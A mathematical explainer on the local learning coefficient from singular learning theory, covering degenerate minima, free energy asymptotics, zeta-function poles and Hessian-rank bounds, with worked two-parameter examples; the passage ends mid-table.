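# The local learning coefficient of a trained network

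## Loss landscapes, degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined for one setting of a model's parameters, such as a neural network's weights at the end of training. Other settings nearby perform almost as well, and the LLC measures how fast their volume shrinks as the permitted gap in performance goes to zero. When the LLC is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so the setting has many near-equivalents around it and counts as simple in a Bayesian analysis.

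The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. His 2001 paper *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* introduced a learning coefficient for a whole family of models, and his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* set out the full theory. Algebraic geometers call this coefficient the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) extended it to individual parameter settings. Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei wrote the paper's first version, and Zach Furman and George Wang joined them for a revision published at the AISTATS conference in 2025.

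### Parameters and losses

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest have trillions, according to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026). Let w be the list of all the weights and d its length, so that each setting of the weights is a point in d-dimensional space.

Given an input x, the network at w assigns probabilities p(y|x,w) to the possible answers y. Its loss on one example is the negative log likelihood, −log p(y|x,w), taken at the answer that actually occurred. That is zero if the network gave the answer probability one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. Averaging over the n training examples gives the training loss:

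L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i|x_i,w)

The population loss L(w) is the same average over the true distribution that the examples come from. That distribution is unknown, so nobody can compute L exactly. Training instead uses L_n, which approaches L at any fixed w as n grows. Lau and colleagues point out that this setup is general enough to include mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for predicting quantities and categories.

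We can picture the loss as a height above each point of parameter space. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps downhill and, if it succeeds, ends near a local minimum w*. The Hessian at w*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, determines the shape of the loss near w* to second order. Its eigenvalues h_1, …, h_d are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions, and at a minimum none of them is negative. If all are positive, the minimum is the bottom of a bowl. If at least one is zero, the minimum is degenerate, and along each direction with zero curvature the loss stays level or rises more slowly than quadratically.

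### Many weights, one function

Neural networks usually have degenerate minima, because many weight settings compute exactly the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue the known reasons in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The simplest is that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent orderings. This multiplies the number of minima but doesn't make any of them flatter, because the copies are generally at separate points.

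Rescaling creates flat directions in the loss of a ReLU network. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output, and therefore its loss, unchanged. This gives one free scale factor per hidden ReLU neuron, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). With other activation functions such as tanh, the only rescaling that preserves the output is flipping the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have far more free directions. Each attention head multiplies two weight matrices together, and any invertible matrix can be inserted between them, along with its inverse, without changing the product. For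 a head of width 64, that alone gives 64², or 4,096, free directions.

If these generic symmetries were the only source of degeneracy, one could divide out the redundancy and go back to classical statistics. Murfet calls them "kind of boring" for that reason in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. The more interesting freedoms exist only at some settings of the weights. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect and can take any values, whereas a small nonzero outgoing weight would remove most of that freedom. The amount and kind of degeneracy therefore vary across the landscape, so a number that measures degeneracy at one place can carry information about the solution found there.

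### Regular and singular models

Statisticians call models without these complications regular. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. Otherwise, it is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the model's distribution changes in each direction in parameter space. At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution exactly, it equals the Hessian of the population loss.

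Much of textbook statistics assumes regularity, and standard linear regression is regular. Liam Carroll's explainer *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* lists layered neural networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines among the singular models. Regularity also fails by a wide margin in practice. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, observes that generally far fewer than d curvatures are nonzero near the weights that deep learning reaches.

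### Why half the parameter count measures complexity in a regular model

Take a minimum w* of a regular model and let the loss exceed its value there by less than a tolerance ε. Call the volume of the parameters near w* that qualify V(ε). Close to w* the loss is a quadratic bowl, so a step of length u along the i-th perpendicular direction costs ½h_i u². The permitted steps in that direction are the ones shorter than √(2ε/h_i), and the qualifying region is an ellipsoid with those half-widths. Each of the d directions contributes one factor of √ε, hence

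V(ε) ≈ c ε^(d/2)

with a constant c that depends on the curvatures. When ε falls to a quarter, every half-width halves and the volume drops by a factor of 2^d. A steeper or shallower bowl changes c and leaves the exponent alone. The exponent d/2 is therefore the same at every minimum of a regular model, and cannot tell one from another.

The exponent matters because of what it does to a Bayesian learner. Such a learner begins with a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters chosen before any data arrive, and then multiplies the weight of each parameter by the probability that parameter gave to the data, which is exp(−nL_n(w)). The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total that remains:

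F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

It is low when the model, prior included, predicted the data well. Roughly speaking, only parameters whose loss lies within about 1/n of the minimum keep much weight, since the exponential crushes the rest. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume law shows that these occupy a volume of order n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of that is (d/2) log n. Levine gets the same term by expanding the log likelihood to second order and evaluating the resulting Gaussian integral. Up to an error that stays bounded as n grows,

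F_n = nL_n(w₀) + (d/2) log n

where w₀ is the minimizer of the population loss. The first term is the total loss of the best parameter, and the second is a charge for complexity. With a million training examples the charge comes to about 6.9 per parameter, in natural logarithms. A regular model with one extra parameter has to reduce the total training loss by more than that, once n is large, to come out ahead. Statisticians use this trade-off, evaluated at the best-fitting parameter, as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

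### Watanabe's replacement

The derivation fails when a curvature h_i is zero, because the half-width √(2ε/h_i) becomes infinite, and so does c. Levine uses the example of a loss with two parameters that exceeds its minimum by a²b² on the square where both run from −1 to 1. Every point on either axis is a minimum. The region where a²b² stays below ε is a cross-shaped neighborhood of the two axes instead of an ellipsoid, and its area is √ε (4 + 2 log(1/ε)). At ε = 0.0001 that is about 0.224, roughly 700 times the area of 0.00031 for the regular bowl a² + b² at the same tolerance. The exponent of ε drops from 1 to 1/2 because the loss rises in only one direction at most points of the cross, and the crossing itself contributes the logarithm.

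Watanabe proved that this pattern is general. For a loss that is analytic (given by a convergent power series around each point), the volume of near-optimal parameters, weighted by the prior, behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. Here λ is a positive rational number, the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number between 1 and d, its multiplicity. The free energy changes to match:

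F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

again up to a bounded error. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the old formula returns. With the usual priors λ is never larger than d/2. The multiplicity term is normally a correction, as log log n is only 2.6 at a million examples, where log n is 13.8. The theorem also needs a technical condition on how much the log likelihood varies between examples. It holds whenever some parameter reproduces the truth exactly; for networks trained on real data, Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is.

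The learning coefficient can be much smaller than d/2. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, a short forerunner of the 2001 paper, Watanabe calculated the learning coefficient of a network with two tanh neurons and four parameters, a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x), for data whose true regression function is zero. It is 2/3, while half the parameter count is 2. With a million examples, the complexity penalty is about 9.2, compared with 27.6 under BIC.

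It matters a good deal here that the true function is zero, because the learning coefficient depends jointly on the model, the data distribution and the prior. An even smaller network shows the dependence on the data. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) considers networks that compute b·aʳxʳ, with two parameters a and b and a fixed power r of at least 2. When r = 2 and the data come from the zero function, λ is 1/4. The minimizers then form two crossing lines, and near one of them the loss grows only as a fourth power. If the data come from any other function the network can represent with parameters inside the permitted range, λ is 1/2, and the minimizers form smooth curves with one direction across them in which the loss increases. Counting parameters would give 1 in both cases. Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*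 (2022) points out the difficulty that λ depends on an unknown distribution.

The prior usually matters less, since any smooth prior that is positive around the minimizers yields the same λ. Watanabe gives Jeffreys' prior as an exception. This standard "objective" prior is zero exactly at the singularities, which raises λ to at least d/2, so the singular model loses its advantage.

### From a model class to one trained network

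The free energy and λ describe a whole model class. The free energy integrates over every parameter the network could have had, and λ reflects the most degenerate of the optimal parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes λ as the infimum of the local coefficients over the optimal parameters. Training, however, produces a single point w*, which is probably not optimal. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the scarcity of global minimizers in practice as the reason for wanting a local version of λ. Such a version would have to measure the complexity of the network at w*.

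A network's minima can differ even to leading order, unlike those of a regular model. Murfet illustrates this on AXRP with a loss landscape in ten variables that has minima at several heights. Near the lowest minimum the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, near a higher one like a sum of nine, and near one higher still like a sum of eight. The local learning coefficient in each case is half the number of squares, which gives 5, 4.5 and 4, so the minima that fit worse are simpler.

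Something similar happens in a tiny network studied by Chen, Lau and colleagues in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). The network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. It has 18 parameters, made up of a two-dimensional weight vector and a bias for each input. At one critical point (a place where the loss has zero slope), the six vectors form a regular hexagon. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions remain that do, and the local coefficient is 8.5. At another critical point, five vectors form a pentagon and the model does not represent the sixth input, whose vector and bias add three more free directions. The coefficient there is 7. The pentagon is simpler but fits worse, with a loss of 0.06874 compared with 0.04819 for the hexagon. The learning coefficient of the class does not reflect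 the difference between them, because V(ε) excludes a solution with higher loss once ε is small enough.

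## Defining the coefficient at a single parameter

A coefficient that distinguishes the hexagon from the pentagon has to measure volume only near the solution of interest. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), the first version of the paper that introduced the local coefficient, treats a neighborhood of that solution as the entire parameter space and applies Watanabe's theory inside it.

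### Volume inside a ball

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and let B be a closed ball centered on w* in which no parameter has a lower loss than w*. V(ε) is now the volume of the part of B where L(w) − L(w*) < ε. If L is analytic, this volume obeys the same law as before:

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as ε goes to zero. Once the ball is small enough, λ and m no longer depend on its radius. The exponent λ is then the local learning coefficient λ(w*), and m is the local multiplicity.

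The ball must not contain any point with lower loss than w*. If it did, a region around that point would satisfy the inequality at every tolerance ε, so V(ε) would approach a positive volume instead of zero as ε shrinks, and the exponent would be zero.

The two-parameter loss w₁² + w₂², which has a minimum of zero at the origin, illustrates the law. The region where the loss is at most ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. This λ is the regular value, half the number of parameters.

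The loss w₁²w₂² gives the cross-shaped region from the previous section, where |w₁w₂| < √ε. We compute its area in the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, which gives the same exponent as a ball. In the quadrant where both are positive, if w₁ is below √ε, every w₂ satisfies the condition, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger w₁, w₂ must be below √ε/w₁, and integrating this bound from w₁ = √ε to 1 adds √ε log(1/√ε). The four quadrants together give √ε (4 + 2 log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

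The exponent estimated at a finite tolerance ε is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε, which converges slowly as ε shrinks when the multiplicity is above 1. For the cross, the slope is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and still only 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸, so the minimum looks more degenerate than it is at any practical tolerance.

For w₁²w₂⁴ the condition becomes |w₁|w₂² < √ε. In the positive quadrant, every w₁ qualifies while w₂ is below ε^(1/4), and beyond that w₁ can go only up to √ε/w₂². The total over the square is

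V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2)

so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001 the area is 0.76, which is 19% of the square and more than three times the area of the cross. Cutting the tolerance to a sixteenth eventually cuts the volume to a sixteenth for the bowl, but only to a half for w₁²w₂⁴. Up to a constant factor, this loss belongs to an actual network: it is the population loss of b·a²x² for data from the zero function, the case with λ = 1/4 in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*.

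### How small the ball has to be

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes but rises from them at different rates. Near (1, 0) it grows as the fourth power of w₂, so the region where the loss is below ε is a strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/4). The coefficient there is 1/4, as at the origin. Near (0, 1) the loss grows as the square of w₁, so the strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/2) and the coefficient is 1/2.

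A ball around (0, 1) with radius below 1 meets only the vertical axis, and the exponent is 1/2. If the radius is above 1, the ball also contains a piece of the horizontal axis. The volume there is of order ε^(1/4), which dominates when ε is small, so the exponent is 1/4. At a radius of exactly 1, the ball touches the horizontal axis at a single point, and the exponent is 3/10, which depends on how the ball's boundary curves. Of these three exponents, only 1/2 describes the minimum at (0, 1).

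Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, avoid choosing a radius by defining the coefficient as the limit of the exponent over ever smaller closed balls. They prove that this limit always exists. The exponent stops changing below some positive radius, but that radius depends on the landscape and can be tiny. At (0, 0.1), for instance, the radius has to be less than 0.1. If it is 0.05, the loss stays below 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout the ball, so at any larger tolerance V(ε) is the ball's whole area. Volumes at a tolerance of one in a million therefore can't show that the coefficient at this point is 1/2.

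The coefficient is therefore not a continuous function of the parameter. Along the vertical axis it is 1/2 everywhere except at the origin, where it is 1/4. The coefficient can drop suddenly at a point but cannot jump up at one, because if minimizers with a lower coefficient lay arbitrarily close to w*, every ball around w* would include their larger volume, and w* would have the lower coefficient too.

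Lau and colleagues assume in their results that w* is at least as degenerate as any nearby minimizer, meaning that λ(w*) ≤ λ(P) for every P in the ball with the same loss as w*. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) lists this as an assumption of Lau and colleagues' definition. However, the requirement only limits the size of the ball. It excludes no local minimum of an analytic loss, because every such minimum meets it once the ball is small enough. For example, the point (0, 1) fails the requirement with a ball of radius 1.2 but meets it with a ball of radius 0.5.

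The learning coefficient of the whole model, or global coefficient, is the smallest local coefficient among the global minima. For w₁²w₂⁴ on the square, it is 1/4. Local minima with a higher loss don't count, so a local coefficient can be lower than the global one. In Murfet's ten-variable landscape, the global coefficient is 5, although two minima with higher loss have coefficients of 4.5 and 4. A global minimum picked at random may also have a coefficient above the global one. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* faces this problem in its experiments on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Theory gives the global coefficient, but the measurement is at one random global minimum. The paper says the two should be close, but that this is not certain.

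### The zeta function and the resolution of singularities

Formal treatments usually define the coefficient through an integral instead of a volume. For a complex number z with a positive real part, let

ζ(z) = ∫_B (L(w) − L(w*))^z dw

Lau and colleagues include the prior in this integral, which doesn't change λ(w*) or m if the prior is positive at w*. For negative z the integrand blows up near the minimizers, and the integral diverges once z is negative enough. Analytic continuation still defines the function there, except at isolated poles where it becomes infinite. All the poles are negative real numbers, and the largest is −λ(w*), with order m.

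This agrees with the volume law because ζ can be written as an integral over loss values. The parameters in the ball with excess loss between ε and ε + dε have volume V′(ε)dε, so ζ(z) = ∫ ε^z V′(ε)dε. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the integrand is proportional to ε^(z+λ−1), and its integral down to zero is finite only for z above −λ. On the square, w₁²w₂⁴ gives ζ(z) = 4/((2z+1)(4z+1)), whose poles at −1/4 and −1/2 match the coefficients on the two axes. For w₁²w₂², ζ(z) = 4/(2z+1)², with a double pole at −1/2. The word "threshold" in "real log canonical threshold" comes from the same integral. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, defines the real log canonical threshold as the limiting power c up to which (L(w) − L(w*))^(−c) remains integrable near w*.

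These integrals are easy because each loss is a product of powers. Most losses are not, but Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that a change of variables w = g(u) can bring any analytic loss into that form. In each of several coordinate patches, the excess loss becomes u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element dw becomes |u₁^(h₁)⋯u_d^(h_d)| du times a positive function. Each variable with k_j > 0 then produces a pole at −(h_j+1)/(2k_j), so λ is the minimum of (h_j+1)/(2k_j) over all variables and patches, and m is the largest number of variables in one patch that attain the minimum. For the bowl, substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1+u₂²) and the volume element into |u₁|du, so k₁ = h₁ = 1 and λ = 1. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a network with three parameters and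 the loss (ab+c)² + a²b⁴. The calculation uses four patches and gives λ = 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2. Different changes of variables can bring a loss into this form, but they all give the same λ and m.

Finding such a change of variables is hard, but for two parameters there is a shortcut that uses only the exponents in the loss. Each term of the polynomial gives a point in the plane, so w₁²w₂⁴ gives (2, 4). Take the convex hull of these points together with everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal enters this region at (t, t), the coefficient at the origin is 1/t, provided the coordinates are suitable. For w₁²w₂⁴ the diagonal enters at (4, 4), so the coefficient is 1/4. The coordinates are unsuitable for the loss (w₁ − w₂)², where the diagonal enters at (1, 1). This would give a coefficient of 1, but using w₁ − w₂ as a new coordinate shows that the true value is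 1/2.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first deterministic algorithm that computes the coefficient for every polynomial in two variables, including cases in which earlier procedures never finished. The paper applies the algorithm to networks with polynomial activations that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and shows that the coefficient can fall as layers are added. Practical networks have far more than two parameters, but exact values like these can be used to check sampling methods.

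Published thresholds can differ by a factor of two for the same model because, when the loss is a sum of squares, one can define the threshold from either the loss or the functions before squaring. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, the RLCT of the single function w₁w₂² is 1/2, and halving it gives the learning coefficient 1/4. Aoyagi squares the functions first and gets 1/4 directly. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues write (h_j+1)/k_j, where k_j is the whole exponent of the loss instead of half of it, but this notation does not change the coefficient. Any convention can be checked quickly on a regular model, whose learning coefficient must be d/2.

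### The local free energy

The local free energy of the ball is minus the logarithm of the unnormalized posterior mass inside it:

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Lau and colleagues show that Watanabe's expansion carries over. Up to an error that stays bounded in probability,

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m−1) log log n

The difference between two local free energies is the logarithm of the posterior odds between the two neighborhoods. If the losses are equal, the neighborhood with the lower coefficient eventually has the higher posterior probability as the number of examples n grows, though its advantage may grow slowly. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (w₁−1)²(w₁²+w₂²)⁴, which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. Along the line the coefficient is 1/2. Near the origin the loss grows as the eighth power of the distance, so the disc where the loss is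 below ε has an area proportional to ε^(2/8), and the coefficient is 1/4. The posterior odds in favor of the origin over the line therefore grow as n^(1/4), which is a factor of about 32 at a million examples, ignoring the bounded terms.

In Jin's main example, a worker explains a failed career by her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The excess loss is ½q²[(c−d)² + (q−c)²], where d is a constant between 0 and 1. It is zero on the line q = 0, where she has no ability, and at the point q = c = d, where her circumstances exactly cancel her ability. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but the local coefficient is 1/2 on the line and 1 at the point. Jin proves in general that, among the best-fitting parameters, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest local coefficient, so a Bayesian worker comes to blame her lack of ability.

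When two minima have different losses, which one the posterior favors depends on the amount of data. Suppose one minimum has a loss that is higher by 0.001 per example and a coefficient that is lower by 10. Its disadvantage in fit is 0.001n and its advantage in complexity is 10 log n. If we ignore the smaller terms, these are equal at about 117,000 examples. The posterior favors the simpler minimum below that number and the better-fitting one above it. A low coefficient alone is therefore evidence that the posterior favors a solution only if the alternatives have the same loss.

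### Where trained networks strain the assumptions

The volume definition requires L to have a local minimum at finite weights and to be analytic near it. The free energy expansion also requires a condition on the noise in the training loss. Each of these conditions may fail in real networks.

Training lowers L_n rather than L and usually stops after a fixed number of steps, so the final weights are almost never an exact local minimum of L. If L has a slope there, a region of lower loss borders those weights, V(ε) approaches a positive volume as ε → 0, and the definition gives nothing useful. The theoretical coefficient of a trained network must therefore refer to a nearby minimum of L, which nobody can observe. Neighboring minimizers can have different coefficients, as w₁²w₂⁴ shows.

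Replacing L with L_n would make the definition computable in principle, but the result would be a different quantity. If a network with a single output fits its n training examples exactly under squared error, L_n is an average of n squares. If the n outputs can also vary independently as the weights change, the exponent is n/2, whatever the task. With a thousand examples, it would be 500 whether the labels follow a simple rule or are random.

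The loss may also have no minimum at finite weights. For example, suppose a classifier has one weight w, takes inputs of +1 or −1, and gives the label matching the input's sign a probability of 1/(1+e^(−w)). If 1% of labels are wrong, the population loss has its minimum at w = log 99, or about 4.6. If every label is right, the loss is log(1+e^(−w)), which falls toward zero as w grows but never reaches it. A larger network that classifies its data perfectly has the same problem under cross-entropy, because scaling up its last layer raises the probabilities of the correct labels. Confining the weights to a bounded set puts the minimum on the set's boundary, whereas Watanabe assumes a minimizer in the interior. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can create a minimum at finite weights, but of the penalized loss instead of L.

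Analyticity guarantees that the volume follows a power law. The function exp(−1/w²), set to 0 at w = 0, is infinitely differentiable and has its minimum there, but it is not analytic at zero. Its V(ε) is 2/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. ReLU networks are not analytic in their weights, because each neuron has a kink. Averaging over inputs smooths the loss somewhat but doesn't make it analytic. For a single neuron ReLU(x − w), with x uniform between −1 and 1 and a true value of w = 0, the mean squared error is w²/2 − w³/3 for positive w and w²/2 − w³/6 for negative w. The third derivative jumps at zero, but the loss is quadratic to leading order, so the exponent is still 1/2. Aoyagi treats ReLU networks with one hidden layer by dividing the inputs into regions according to which neurons are active, since the network behaves like a linear one within each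 region. The general theorems don't automatically cover deeper ReLU networks.

Let r(x,w) be the log likelihood ratio between w* and w on one example, so that its average is the excess loss. The condition on noise, which Watanabe calls relatively finite variance, requires that all the minimizers in the ball give the same predictions and that the average of r² be at most a constant multiple of the average of r. Then if w is almost as good as w*, the two fit the training data almost equally well. If two minimizers made different predictions, their total training losses would differ by chance by an amount of order √n, even though their population losses are equal. At a million examples, √n is 1,000 and log n is 13.8, so this chance difference could easily outweigh the complexity term.

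The condition holds for regular models and for models that can reproduce the truth exactly, such as a network trained on labels from another network of the same kind. Watanabe states that it fails in general when the model is singular and cannot represent the truth, which is presumably the case for most networks trained on real data. *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (2010) says only that a closely related condition may or may not hold in such cases. This related condition requires the excess loss of w to be at least a fixed fraction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions of w are from those of the best parameter. Without it, the theory can still be developed but becomes considerably more difficult, according to *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023). The volume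 definition still applies, because it involves only L and no sample, but it is uncertain whether λ(w*) still controls the posterior.

The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labeled examples. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the agent's own. They weight each parameter by the exponential of minus n times its estimated regret and prove a free energy formula in which the local coefficient of the regret function replaces λ(w*). Their main assumption is that no possible episode earns more than the optimal expected return from its starting state. This holds in a deterministic environment if the model contains an optimal policy, but a lucky episode can violate it in a stochastic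 one. At global minima the assumption implies the required bound on noise. The bound needs separate verification at degenerate local minima that are not global, where an agent would pause on its way to a better policy.

Elliott and colleagues tested the resulting predictions on an agent that learns to reach cheese in a small grid. The agent first moved up or left at random, and later headed straight for the cheese. Its estimated coefficient rose rapidly each time the regret dropped. During the final stage, the estimate drifted down in every run, although the policy hardly changed.

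## How the coefficient relates to the rank of the Hessian

For a regular model, all d eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, so λ(w*) = d/2. At a degenerate minimum, only r of the eigenvalues are nonzero, where r is the rank of the Hessian, and λ(w*) is at least r/2. It equals r/2 for one kind of degenerate minimum and is larger for all others.

### Minima where the rank is enough

A linear network with one hidden neuron and two weights, a and b, is trained to return its input unchanged. Up to a constant factor, its loss is (ab − 1)², and its minima form the hyperbola ab = 1. At (1, 1), the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the tangent to the hyperbola. In the coordinates y = ab − 1 and a, the loss is y². The parameters with loss below ε form a strip around the curve with width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2, which is half the rank of the Hessian.

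Lau and colleagues call a minimum w* minimally singular when the minima near it form a smooth set and the directions with zero curvature are exactly the directions along that set. The Morse–Bott lemma then gives coordinates near w* in which the excess loss is y₁² + … + y_r² and the other d − r coordinates have no effect. V(ε) is a constant times the volume of an r-dimensional ball of radius √ε, so λ = r/2 and m = 1. The hexagon in the toy model of superposition is an example, with r = 17 and λ = 8.5.

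Applying the lemma directly requires knowing all the minima near w*. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* shows that a rank calculation is sometimes enough for networks with polynomial activations that can reproduce the truth exactly. For these networks, the Hessian has the same rank as the derivative of the map from weights to functions. A small change of the weights can raise this rank but cannot lower it, so if the rank at w* is already the largest the architecture allows, it is constant nearby. The constant rank theorem then gives coordinates in which the map keeps r of them and discards the rest, so λ = r/2 again.

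The result implies that the coefficient does not drop where the set of functions a network can represent crosses itself, as long as every weight setting that computes the function at the crossing has maximal rank. This is because the weights near any one of these settings produce only one of the crossing branches.

### Splitting off the squares

At other degenerate minima, some directions with zero curvature don't run along a set of minima. The splitting lemma separates these directions from the curved ones, and Muta and Imaizumi prove it in the form needed here.

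Rotate the coordinates so that u stands for the r curved directions and v for the d − r directions with zero curvature. For each fixed v close to w*, the loss curves upward in u and has a single lowest point. Let g(v) be the excess loss at that lowest point, and measure u from there. The loss at fixed v is then g(v) plus a term that grows quadratically in u, and a final stretching of u turns this term into a sum of squares:

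L(w) − L(w*) = u₁² + … + u_r² + g(v)

The remainder g is never negative. Its value, slope and curvature are all zero at w*.

Since g(v) is the lowest loss available at a given v, finding it means following the valley floor, which may curve. For example, (x − y²)² has a Hessian of rank 1 at the origin, with zero curvature in the y direction. The loss along the y axis is y⁴, but setting x = y² brings it to zero for every y, so g is zero, the minima form a parabola and λ = 1/2. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives the example (x + y)² + y⁴, whose Hessian at the origin also has rank 1. For each y, the loss is lowest at x = −y, which leaves g(y) = y⁴, so λ = 3/4.

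The coefficient of the whole loss follows from the posterior integral, which factorizes because u and v no longer interact:

∫∫ exp(−n|u|² − n g(v)) du dv = ∫ exp(−n|u|²) du × ∫ exp(−n g(v)) dv

The first factor is proportional to n^(−r/2). The second falls as n^(−λ(g)), up to powers of log n, where λ(g) is the coefficient of g treated as a loss in its own right. Hence

λ(w*) = r/2 + λ(g)

If g is zero throughout a neighborhood, λ(g) = 0 and the minimum is minimally singular. Otherwise, λ(g) is positive. So λ(w*) is at least r/2, with equality only at minimally singular minima.

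### Why the rest adds at most a quarter per direction

The remainder g has no terms of first or second order. It has no cubic terms either, because a cubic term changes sign when v is replaced by −v, so a short step in one of the two directions would bring the loss below its value at the minimum w*. The loss can still have cubic terms that mix u and v, such as −2xy² in (x − y²)², but they disappear when we measure u from the valley floor.

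So near w* there is a constant C with g(v) ≤ C|v|⁴. Every v shorter than (ε/C)^(1/4) then keeps g below ε, and these v fill a volume proportional to ε^((d−r)/4). This means λ(g) is at most (d − r)/4, and together with the lower bound we get

r/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Each nonzero curvature adds exactly 1/2 to the coefficient, and each zero curvature adds between 0 and 1/4 on average.

*The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (Bushnaq, 2024), an online post, proved the upper bound. The first version divided d − r by 3, as a leading cubic term would allow, and Dmitry Vaintrob then pointed out that the divisor could be improved to 4. The lower bound was already known, and a commenter on the post supplied the proof by splitting and adding. Bushnaq had not found the upper bound in the literature, and Murfet had not heard of it, but Lin had an equivalent result for losses that lie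 between two constant multiples of a sum of squares, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2017.

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* tightens Lin's bound by first removing the directions that come from the network's symmetries. If there are s of these directions and no neuron is redundant, the upper bound falls by s/4, to (d − s + r)/4, because g doesn't depend on them and they therefore contribute nothing to λ(g).

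The upper bound is attained if the fourth-order part of g is positive in every direction, since g then also lies above a multiple of |v|⁴. Mixture models are natural examples. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, considers an equal mixture of two coins, each tossed twice, when the truth is a single fair coin. The parameter θ₁ moves the average of the coins' biases, and θ₂ moves the biases apart. Changing the average alters the distribution to first order. Moving the biases apart by ±θ₂ changes the probability of two heads only from 1/4 to 1/4 + θ₂², because swapping the coins must leave the effect unchanged. The loss is therefore θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ to leading order, the rank is 1, and λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

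Kurumadani's general formula covers models in which the v directions first affect the log likelihood at order k. If that effect is independent of the first-order effects of u in every direction, then

λ(w*) = r/2 + (d − r)/(2k)

This equals the upper bound when k = 2 and approaches the lower bound as k grows. In a follow-up paper, *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, Kurumadani (2024) lets the proportions of the two coins vary as a third parameter. When both coins are fair, changing the proportions doesn't change the model's distribution. The rank is still 1 and λ is still 3/4, now strictly between the bounds of 1/2 and 1.

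The independence condition is sufficient but not necessary for reaching the upper bound. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, yet its coefficient at the origin is 1/2, the largest value possible in two dimensions when the Hessian has rank 0.

### Two ways of counting and how they fail

Comparing two minima by the rank of the Hessian, or by the dimension of the set of minima, can give the wrong answer about which has the larger local learning coefficient. The rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature, and the dimension is the number of directions along which the loss is exactly constant.

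| Excess loss | Minimum | Rank | Exactly flat directions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁−1)²(w₁²+w₂²)⁴ | any point on the line w₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
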